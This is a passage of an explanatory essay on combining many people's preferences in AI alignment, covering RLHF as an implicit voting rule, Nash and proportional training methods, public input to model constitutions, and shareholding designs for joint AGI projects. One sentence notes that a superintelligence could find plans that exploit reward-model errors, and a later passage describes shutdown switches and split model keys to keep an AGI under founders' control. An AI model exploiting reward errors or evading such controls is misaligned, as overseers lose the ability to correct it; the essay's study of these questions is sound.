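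In ordinary politics, nearly half of a population can strike, refuse to pay taxes or take up arms, and that possibility restrains a narrow majority. Cederborg notes that it would not restrain a majority served by a superintelligence. The losers might also never get another vote, whereas an elected government usually has to think about the next election.

A reader of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* replied that developers of the first very capable AIs are unlikely to have them follow the combined values of humanity, because AIs that follow instructions will be easier to build. This is plausible, but the same problem can arise in a smaller group. If three partners can give instructions and a majority decides when they conflict, two of them can do to the third what the 51 percent could do to the rest.

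### Changing the voters instead of the votes

Strategic voters misreport their own preferences. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways to influence a vote by changing who counts, what they value or how the AI combines their values. The designers can influence the vote openly by giving a say only to their allies, asking loaded questions or grouping voters to favor one side, as in gerrymandering. Outsiders can hack the system or feed it misleading data.

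The Moral Machine's designers had this kind of power even if they didn't mean to use it. Their dilemmas recorded the victims' sex, fitness and profession, so the model gave those features weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that some people would object to a car that used them to decide whom to spare. The dilemmas left out how likely each victim was to die, so nobody could vote on whether that should matter. The voters were whoever visited the website, and an organised group could have sent its members there.

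A more powerful AI makes the incentives dangerous. Baum imagines one country that spends its money on AI research and another that spends it on weapons. The first builds a superintelligence and tells it to follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everybody in the first, so the AI follows the survivors' values. The attack would be abhorrent, but a government that feared permanent rule by foreign values might consider it, and might misjudge the consequences as badly as governments once misjudged those of nuclear war. Past killings also affect whose values count. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, and they would be a much larger share of the world's voters if colonisers had not killed so many of them.

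People can also change what living voters want. Baum lists propaganda, disinformation and forced assimilation, but points out that teaching and honest argument change people's values too. A rule against all influence would therefore forbid moral progress. Somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and Baum argues that the designers can't leave this to the vote itself, just as they can't leave it to the vote to decide who counts. Even a standard that requires only that the vote count the right people fails in the case of the two countries, because if only the living have a say, a vote that leaves out the dead meets the standard.

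Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose extending collective decisions to the whole development of an AI, including whether to build it, what data to use and what to train it for. That would give the public a say in choices like the Moral Machine's list of features. They also want a democratic process, perhaps a council advised by experts, to decide how much weight each group gets. But somebody must first choose the council, which is the difficulty Baum describes.

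Partners who sign a contract can at least define the electorate as of a past date and keep counting members who have died since. They would need a record of what the dead wanted, and propaganda would still work on the living.

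## How language models combine many people's judgments

The Moral Machine's designers set out to combine people's judgments. Companies that train chatbots also do this, often without choosing a rule for it. Their usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe in three steps:

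1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, to all the raters' choices together.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

The second step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 means 73 percent and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. The developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

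This treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors about which answer is better. If raters disagree because they want different things, the score becomes a compromise between their preferences. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the formula for fitting a model to conflicting preferences is therefore an aggregation rule, whether or not its designers acknowledge it.

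### Two groups of raters and one score

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and every pair is compared equally often.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** | **1.55** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

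B gets the highest score, although most raters think A is the best answer. Raising B's score slightly makes the reward model predict more wins for B, which improves the fit if the model was predicting too few and worsens it if the model was predicting too many. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual average win rate. The model wrongly predicts that B will beat A 58 percent of the time and C 82 percent of the time, but the average of these predictions, 70 percent, is correct.

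Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted average, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual averages. The Borda count gives the same order, because an answer's average is its Borda score divided by the maximum possible score. Halpern and colleagues prove this in general for a reward model that has unlimited data and can give each answer any score.

The third step can turn a small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to

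(its chance before training) × e^(β × score),

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If all three answers were equally likely before training, B's chance becomes 51 percent when β is 1 and more than 95 percent when β is 10. A's chance falls from 38 percent to less than 5 percent.

Many developers replace the raters' split choices with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the example, A wins both of its contests, so it would now get the highest score. This is a different voting rule, Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore determine which group of raters gets the result it prefers.

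If Ana, Ben and Chloe were the only raters and compared plans P, Q and R, plan R would come first again. It would win 67 percent of its comparisons, while P and Q would each win 42 percent, counting Ben's tie between P and Q as half a vote for each.

### Paraphrases, blandness and strength of feeling

Halpern and colleagues use requirements from social choice theory to look for faults in this kind of training. One fault, shared with the Borda count, is that adding near-copies of an option can change which option wins. Ana could exploit this with copies of plan P. The fault matters more for language models because they can express the same answer in many ways. If the example also included three paraphrases of A, which raters liked as much as the original, A's average would be 54 percent and B's would be 52 percent. A would overtake B even though nobody's opinion had changed.

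One fix is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Developers must then decide how to measure the similarity between two texts, and that choice can also affect which answer wins.

The Borda count also favours compromises, which is why B beats the Condorcet winner, A, in the original example. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

A more basic problem is that choices between two answers, like rankings, don't measure how much raters care. Indifferent raters will split evenly between two answers, and so will two equal camps with strong opposing views. If one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest, the totals are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first. With only one comparison per rater, developers can't tell whether raters are indifferent or divided. Asking each rater twice can help, because indifferent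 people will contradict themselves more often than committed people. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how preferences are distributed. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### When the reward model overrules everybody

The Borda count never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers. But a real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from features of the text instead of giving each answer an independent score. Luise Ge and others proved in 2024 that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting model can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers.

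Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with a case that has only one rater. Here it is with specific numbers, for a rater who values the second feature ten times as much as the first:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

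The only rater prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose the reward model's weights have a limited total size. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature. C then scores about −0.01 and B scores 0, even though the rater prefers C to B.

The problem can arise even if developers don't impose such a limit. When raters disagree, a large gap between two scores fits some of their choices very badly, so the fitting process keeps the weights small.

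Hollender and Kraiczy are mainly interested in training that follows written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they treat each principle as a voter. Overruling a unanimous vote then means scoring one answer above another that is more helpful and less toxic.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can fail in the same way. In one proof, the score can be any polynomial of the features up to a fixed degree, and in another, it comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. Three voters are enough in both cases, but the polynomial proof uses more answers as the degree rises, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The proofs don't establish how often such failures occur in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failures can also occur in the much larger networks behind language models.

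Better data can prevent the failure for weighted sums. In the example, the comparisons with A outweighed the one between B and C because A differed much more from the others. If the comparisons instead cover every possible direction of difference equally, all the differences are the same size, and at least two voters have different priorities, the fitted model follows every unanimous preference, including those about answers that weren't in the data. Developers can rescale the differences to a common size, but they may have to collect new comparisons to cover missing directions.

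Even ideal data doesn't make the model follow every majority preference, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51 percent of voters had one set of priorities and 49 percent had another, a model that always followed the majority would have to adopt the first set completely, then switch to the second if two voters in a hundred changed sides.

### The price of following unanimous and majority preferences

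Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far a weighted sum has to be adjusted to follow both unanimous and majority preferences. Suppose length is the only feature, and the answers are short, medium and long. A weighted sum can favour longer or shorter answers, but it can never put the medium one first. A separate correction to the medium answer's score would solve this. The researchers look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous and majority preference. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the researchers drop some of them to break it.

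This is always possible. In the worst case, the total correction grows with the square of the number of answers, multiplied by the minimum gap the method requires between two scores. But the corrections apply only to answers in the training data, so they do not help when a chatbot writes something new. The researchers therefore designed a second method that also penalises the weighted sum itself for each comparison it gets wrong.

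They tested both methods on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to draft statements for groups of people who disagree. In each of 2,710 elections, five people had ranked four statements. They used 500 of these elections at a time and represented each statement as 768 numbers. They checked the scores without the corrections, which is how a chatbot would have to use them.

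| Method | All violations | Unanimous preferences violated | Other majority preferences violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Corrections and a penalty for errors | **1.39%** | **0.44%** | **1.72%** |

The standard method therefore also fails outside artificial examples, and most of its failures could have been avoided with the same features. The corrections were also small, totaling about 0.002 with the first method. Corrections alone, with no weighted sum, would have needed up to 0.02. But these percentages are for the comparisons that the researchers used to fit the models, so they don't show how well the methods would predict people's views of new statements, which is what a chatbot's reward model has to do.

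### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers can also drop the single score instead of repairing it. Nash learning from human feedback uses a model that predicts which of any two answers raters would prefer. Developers train the language model against versions of itself, rewarding answers that raters are predicted to prefer to the opponent's. The aim is to approach a version that no other can beat more than half the time. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution.

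For a single prompt, and without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery. With the two groups of raters above, the model always chooses A. If majority preferences run in a cycle, the model varies its answers, whereas a reward model has to rank one of them first. Exact copies of an answer no longer affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can.

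Nash learning also limits how much value a population can lose from developers not knowing how strongly people feel. Suppose each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each rater, and let η measure how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. When η is high, raters usually choose that answer even if they value it only slightly more, so their choices reveal less about the strength of their preferences. In the worst case, the best available answer is worth about η/2 times as much to the population as the result of Nash learning. No method that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee better. For RLHF without the penalty, the worst-case factor is at least about η. If η is 20, the factor is about 10 for Nash learning and at least about 20 for RLHF without the penalty.

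This is a real advantage when the population's total benefit is what matters, but a consistent majority still gets its way every time.

### Answers in proportion to the population

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to give each group of raters a share of the answers that reflects its size. It begins with a population almost evenly split between two answers. If 51 percent prefer the first, both RLHF and Nash learning can lead the model to give that answer every time. If two people in a hundred then change their minds, the model switches completely to the second answer.

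A random dictator would avoid this, but comparisons alone don't show how many people have each answer as their favourite. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison is then a tie, and A is the favourite of half the people. Every comparison is also a tie if half the people rank the answers B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B, but then A is nobody's favourite.

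Comparisons do set an upper limit on that number. If only 40 percent of people prefer B to A, no more than 40 percent can have B as their favourite. Kim and colleagues set each answer's limit at the lowest share of people who prefer it to any one rival, then make its probability proportional to that limit. With the two groups of raters above, the limits are 60 percent for A, 40 percent for B and zero for C. These add up to 100 percent, so the model gives each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size.

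For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the limits are 1/3 for P, 1/3 for Q and 2/3 for R. Dividing each limit by their sum gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

| Method | Choice | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (if the training pushes hard) or Nash learning | R | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Proportional method | P 1/4, Q 1/4, R 1/2 | 4.25 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Random dictator | P 1/3, R 2/3 | 4 | 5.67 | 5 |

Ana does much better than under the other two training methods. Q is nobody's favourite, but it still gets a chance because the comparisons can't rule out that someone likes it best.

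The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. If a fraction *w* of the population shares a favourite answer, misreporting can't raise that answer's probability above (1 + *w*)/2. This limit is loose, since it would let 20 percent of people get their favourite answer 60 percent of the time, but RLHF and Nash learning have no such limit. However, the method can't always choose a Condorcet winner, and Kim and colleagues prove that no proportional method can. They add a setting that lets developers move gradually from proportional answers towards majority rule.

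A test of the method on film recommendations used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the RLHF recommendations to randomly chosen films 78 percent of the time, and the Nash learning recommendations 77 percent of the time. Both methods gave at least one group's favourite film no chance of being recommended. The proportional method's recommendations beat random ones only 60 percent of the time, but every group's favourite got at least 49 percent of its proportional share.

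The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated raters. The worst-served group got 9 percent of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a set of ordinary instructions, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the raters, the worst-served group's share rose from 38 to 50 percent when the groups preferred different styles, but barely changed when they wanted different levels of expertise.

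Like the random dictator, the proportional method suits repeated decisions better than a single irreversible one. It is also risky when some people's favourites are dangerous. If 1 percent of raters want a chatbot to help with poisonings, then under a proportional method some of the chatbot's answers will go to them unless the developers exclude those requests first.

Developers can also personalise a model, so that each user gets answers that suit them. Halpern and colleagues warn that this can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also can't settle a decision that everyone has to share, such as the choice between P, Q and R.

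### A constitution that a thousand Americans helped to write

In all these methods, people judge particular answers, but they can also help write the general rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to guide training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public propose and vote on the principles.

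The panel had 1,002 adults in the United States and was representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The voting began with 21 statements, seven of which came directly from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add a statement after voting on 30 others. In total they proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

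The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed some serious proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. A program then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and gave each statement the score

(share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

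The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 86 percent of each group supported would score 0.74 and be included. One that everyone in the first group and 72 percent of the second supported would score 0.72 and be excluded, although average support across the two groups is the same.

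The score resembles the Nash product, but its parties are groups, and it includes neither a fallback nor a measure of how much anyone cares. Both groups count equally whatever their size, so members of the smaller one have more influence per person. This protects a minority only if the program recognises it as a group. A minority of 5 percent scattered across the two groups could unanimously reject a statement without preventing its selection. Dividing people into more groups would protect more minorities, but it would also lower most scores, since multiplying 86 percent support across three groups gives only 0.64.

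The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories and did as well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

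### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec or vote on its rules.

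OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate the public's agreement with the written rules, since OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences.

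Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company was less willing to change its highest-level rules, and it didn't check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

Both projects concentrated on views that most participants shared. The Polis score filters out statements that divide the groups, and OpenAI left disagreements within its panel for future research. This is a sensible way to find chatbot rules that will annoy few people, but like coherence in CEV, it gives no way to choose between Ana's favourite plan and Chloe's.

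### From a chatbot's manners to a superintelligence's goals

These experiments show that a company can collect the views of a thousand people, turn them into rules and train a working model on those rules, but they are weak evidence about how to direct a superintelligence. A panel of 1,000 has one member for every eight million people alive, and these panels left out anyone who had never heard of generative AI or couldn't read English. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged behaviours one at a time, without weighing them against each other or considering wider effects such as mass political persuasion. The questions were about how a chatbot should talk, and participants didn't have to say who should control a powerful AI's resources or what it should do if two governments gave it conflicting orders.

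Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must also generalise from the raters to the whole population, from the test prompts to new ones, and from the answers people have seen to answers they haven't. A superintelligence could propose plans unlike anything a rater has judged, and errors in the model's scores would matter more because a superintelligence would be better at finding plans that score well.

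Like visitors to the Moral Machine, the participants had little reason to lie, so we can't use their broad agreement to predict how people would vote on a superintelligence.

Finally, the developers controlled the process. They chose the panel, the first statements or prompts, the method of selection and the cut-off, and OpenAI's reviewers could reject what the public wanted. The participants could not enforce their advice. Partners who can each build their own AI, or who are paying for a joint one, will expect to share in making the decisions.

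## Votes and profits in proportion to investment: shares in a joint AI project

Business partners usually divide votes and profits according to how much each invested. If Ana pays 50 percent of the cost of a joint AI, Ben 30 percent and Chloe 20 percent, they receive votes and profits in those proportions. This rule doesn't require surveying anyone's preferences or comparing Ana's gains with Chloe's. Votes are harder to divide this way than profits, because a party's share of the votes can be very different from its influence over the result.

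### Voting shares and voting power

Suppose a plan needs two-thirds of the votes. Ana and Ben together have 80 percent and Ana and Chloe have 70, so either pair can pass a plan. Ben and Chloe have only 50, so no plan can pass without Ana. When each partner had one vote, plan R won. Now Ana can block R and propose P, and Ben and Chloe would be better off accepting P than having no deal.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of influence. To calculate it, one lists every group of parties with enough votes to pass a plan. A party is decisive in a group if the group would not have enough votes without it. The party's index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all parties.

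In the example, Ana and Ben can pass a plan, as can Ana and Chloe, or all three together. Ana is decisive in all three groups. Ben and Chloe are each decisive only when paired with Ana, because when all three agree, Ana needs only one of them. Of the five times someone is decisive, three are Ana's, so she has 60 percent of the power and the others have 20 percent each. Ben paid 50 percent more than Chloe but has the same power.

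Small changes in the shares or the threshold can change the index a great deal:

| Shares (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Votes needed | Ana's power | Ben's power | Chloe's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | Two-thirds | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 50, 30, 20 | All | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 49, 31, 20 | More than half | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 52, 28, 20 | More than half | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, Ben and Chloe pay 48 percent of the cost and have no influence at all.

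The index treats every group as equally likely to form, so it reflects the voting rules but not what the parties want. It also doesn't distinguish the power to block a plan from the power to pass one. With 50 percent of the votes and a two-thirds threshold, Ana can block any plan but can't pass one alone. The power to block is most useful to a party that is content with things as they are.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

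In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat, a consortium that owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, presents it as a promising model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as the most capable people.

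Intelsat's members invested capital and received returns on it. Their votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes. Countries that joined later could have at most 17 percent between them, and the rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent.

The allies still had some power, because fourteen kinds of important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States also needed some European support. On some matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

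The United States had the money and technology to build the system alone. It chose to share control partly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which dominating its partners would have undermined. It also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They accepted an American majority in return for a promise to renegotiate later.

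When those negotiations began in 1969, the members disagreed about what should count as a contribution. The *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) record Canada's objection to counting domestic traffic. The Canadian delegate recalled that counting it in 1964 would have entitled the United States and Canada to about 99 percent of the investment.

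Kuwait objected that if shares depended on use alone, fewer than ten countries would control more than two-thirds of them. It proposed dividing 40 percent of the shares equally and the other 60 percent by use. Kuwait estimated that this would reduce the American share from 31.6 to 19.6 percent and raise its own from 0.5 to 0.9 percent.

Kuwait's formula would give Ana 43.3 percent of the votes, Ben 31.3 and Chloe 25.3. With a two-thirds threshold, their power would stay at 60, 20 and 20 percent, because Ben and Chloe together would still have only 56.7 percent of the votes. With a simple majority, any two partners could pass a plan, so each would have a third of the power. Redistributing shares may therefore leave the partners' power unchanged unless the threshold changes too.

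The members didn't adopt Kuwait's formula, but they did limit American power. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in 1973, investment shares followed use, but no member of the board of governors could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. The other governors divided any excess equally. If the board couldn't agree unanimously, a substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

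- At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it.
- All the governors except three supported it, however many votes they had.

With 40 percent of the vote, the United States could stop any proposal from reaching two-thirds. But on a board of twenty, seventeen other governors could overrule it, so the United States needed three of them on its side to block a proposal. A separate assembly, in which every state had one vote, dealt with general policy and long-term aims.

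Intelsat later lost business to domestic and regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a tentative plan on this history. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train powerful models without permission. Half of this would be divided equally among those countries and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

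The plan keeps Intelsat's weighted votes, its American majority and its practice of hiring companies to do the technical work. Like Intelsat, it would start with a temporary agreement, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Unlike Intelsat's members, the founders would fix their shares by treaty instead of adjusting them according to how much each member used the system. They would also ban training frontier models outside the project, whereas Intelsat never had a complete monopoly.

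With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including limits on the AI's goals and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the attached draft treaty omits this condition.

The omission could leave the allies with no power. If the threshold counts only shares that carry votes, then until someone buys the 23 percent, the United States has 52 of the other 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone. The same would be true if companies bought the entire 23 percent. With the founders' condition, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

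The votes would also mean little if the United States could seize the AI. To prevent this, the plan places half of the computing power outside the United States and gives the leaders of every founder access to switches that can shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use it.

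Investment is an imperfect measure of what each country brings to the project. A Dutch company, ASML, makes machines currently needed to make advanced chips, so the Netherlands could demand more than its part of the 15 percent. Taiwan makes the chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

### Open Global Investment

Intelsat's shareholders were governments and telecommunications bodies that governments chose. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let people all over the world buy shares in one or more companies developing AGI. The companies would follow the safety rules of their home country, which would promise not to confiscate them. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Bostrom hopes that powerful people everywhere would then have a personal reason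 to protect the companies, and that rival states would feel less need to race.

Votes need not match profits here either. Bostrom gives the example of a company with three classes of share, A, B and C, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might go only to citizens of countries that accept common AI rules, with class C reserved for founders and other key parties. If one share in a thousand were class C and the rest were class A, the class C holders would outvote everyone else by 1,000 to 999. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread, but selling shares to the public doesn't guarantee that.

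Bostrom argues that the model would still be fairer than a project run by the US government. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. A project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any would score about 0.96, while he estimates that stock ownership worldwide scores between 0.90 and 0.92. That is only slightly better, and still very unequal, as a world where a tenth of the people owned everything would score at least 0.90. The estimate is also for shares in general rather than shares in AI companies. When he wrote, small groups held the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, and several other leading AI companies were private.

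Bostrom's model would be quicker to set up than an Intelsat for AGI because it uses existing company law and private money. Countries other than the host might still prefer a treaty, because the host would normally collect most of the tax on the company's profits and a project run by governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, leave control of AI where it is and share out only the profits. Companies would sign a binding promise to donate part of any "windfall", which the report defines as annual profits of at least about 1 percent of the world's total output. In an earlier paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest rates that rise in steps, like those of an income tax:

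| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe 1 percent of about $2.4 trillion and 20 percent of about $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or nearly 10 percent of its profits. A company whose profits equaled half of world output would owe about 44 percent of them.

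The promise is cheap while such profits seem unlikely. For a company with a 1 percent chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, the 2019 paper puts the expected cost at $649 million in present value. By the same method, a 20 percent chance would raise the cost to about $13 billion. Companies therefore have the most reason to sign while nobody knows who will succeed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that if all the competitors sign, they are racing for a smaller prize.

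O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing windfalls might be better overall, but taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them, and the clause needs only the companies' consent. They also worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying. The clause also counts only profits, so a company that used AGI to gain political power, or sold it cheaply to one government, might owe nothing.

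### What people who invested nothing would receive

The designs differ most in how they treat people who have no money to invest.

| Design | Who decides | Who profits | People who invested nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Member countries, with an American majority | Investors and countries in good standing | Their country may get part of the reserved 10% |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, within the host country's rules | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | Nothing directly, unless a government or charity invests for them |
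| Windfall Clause | The company, within the law | Shareholders and those who receive the donations | Money or services, if profits are large enough |

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose three criteria for dividing the gains from superintelligence:

- **Universal benefit.** Everyone who bears the risk gets a share of the gains. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be in as much danger as its builders if it went wrong.
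- **Epsilon-magnanimity.** If a tiny part of the world's resources could satisfy a value that hardly anyone opposes, someone makes sure that it does. Mathematicians use the Greek letter epsilon for a very small amount.
- **Continuity.** The transition keeps order and doesn't concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than it has to.

They add that most individuals, as well as the United States and China, stand to gain from agreeing to share the benefits before anyone knows who will build superintelligence.

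Forethought's plan comes closest to universal benefit because it reserves shares for countries that invest nothing. But if Azerbaijan's government broke the rules on training AI, the girl would lose her share while bearing the same risk. Even if it followed the rules, the money would go to the government, which might not pass it on. She has no claim to anything under Open Global Investment, and under the Windfall Clause, what she gets depends on the company's profits and on whoever distributes the donations.

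Epsilon-magnanimity is easier to satisfy if the economy grows enormously. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, 5 percent of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. Forethought also allocates 5 percent in proportion to population, but takes it from the project's profits rather than from world output. If those profits equalled world output in 2017, about $81 trillion, the 5 percent would be roughly $530 per person.

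Bostrom suggests that private generosity might be enough. If an investor with 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1 percent of them, each person alive could have ten solar systems. He admits that people who are generous now might behave differently after such a change. The Windfall Clause would at least make such giving a legal obligation.

Shares in proportion to investment seem to do well on continuity, because people who are rich today would stay rich. But income from capital is less evenly spread than income from work. If AGI replaced most workers and its owners kept the proceeds, incomes would become more unequal even if every investor got the share they paid for.

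### Should contributions determine control?

Shares based on contribution attract the parties that a joint project needs most, the countries and companies that could build AGI alone. Such a party will compare the terms with building AGI by itself, and it is unlikely to pay most of the costs for one vote among nearly two hundred. If it refuses to join, the others may have no say at all. Forethought calls its own list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to share control. The shares also help to raise money, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

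The main argument against the rule is that it would carry present inequality into a settlement that might last indefinitely. How much a country can invest depends largely on its history, but everyone would have to live with what the AI did. Counting only money also leaves out other contributions, and almost everyone has made one if training data counts. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that generative AI draws its value from this data, which people took centuries to produce.

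Intelsat's members were able to correct their first division of power because the United States still needed partners and expected its technological lead to shrink. An AGI project might widen that lead. Forethought's plan lets members wait until five years after AGI arrives to agree on permanent terms, and by then the United States might need nothing from the others. Smaller members would therefore be wise to settle those terms before AGI exists, while they can still bargain with their chips, money and talent.

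Unequal shares matter more for votes than for profits. If AGI makes the world vastly richer, a very small share of the profits could still pay for a good life, but a small share of the votes may give no influence. A member with little to invest may gain more from a veto over major decisions than from a few extra percent of the equity.

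## Dividing resources and trading instead of merging goals

Votes matter only when people have to decide something together. Partners in a joint AI could avoid most such decisions by dividing what the AI produces, such as energy, computing power or land in space, and letting each partner use or trade their share as they like. They wouldn't have to combine their utility functions or give the AI a common goal.

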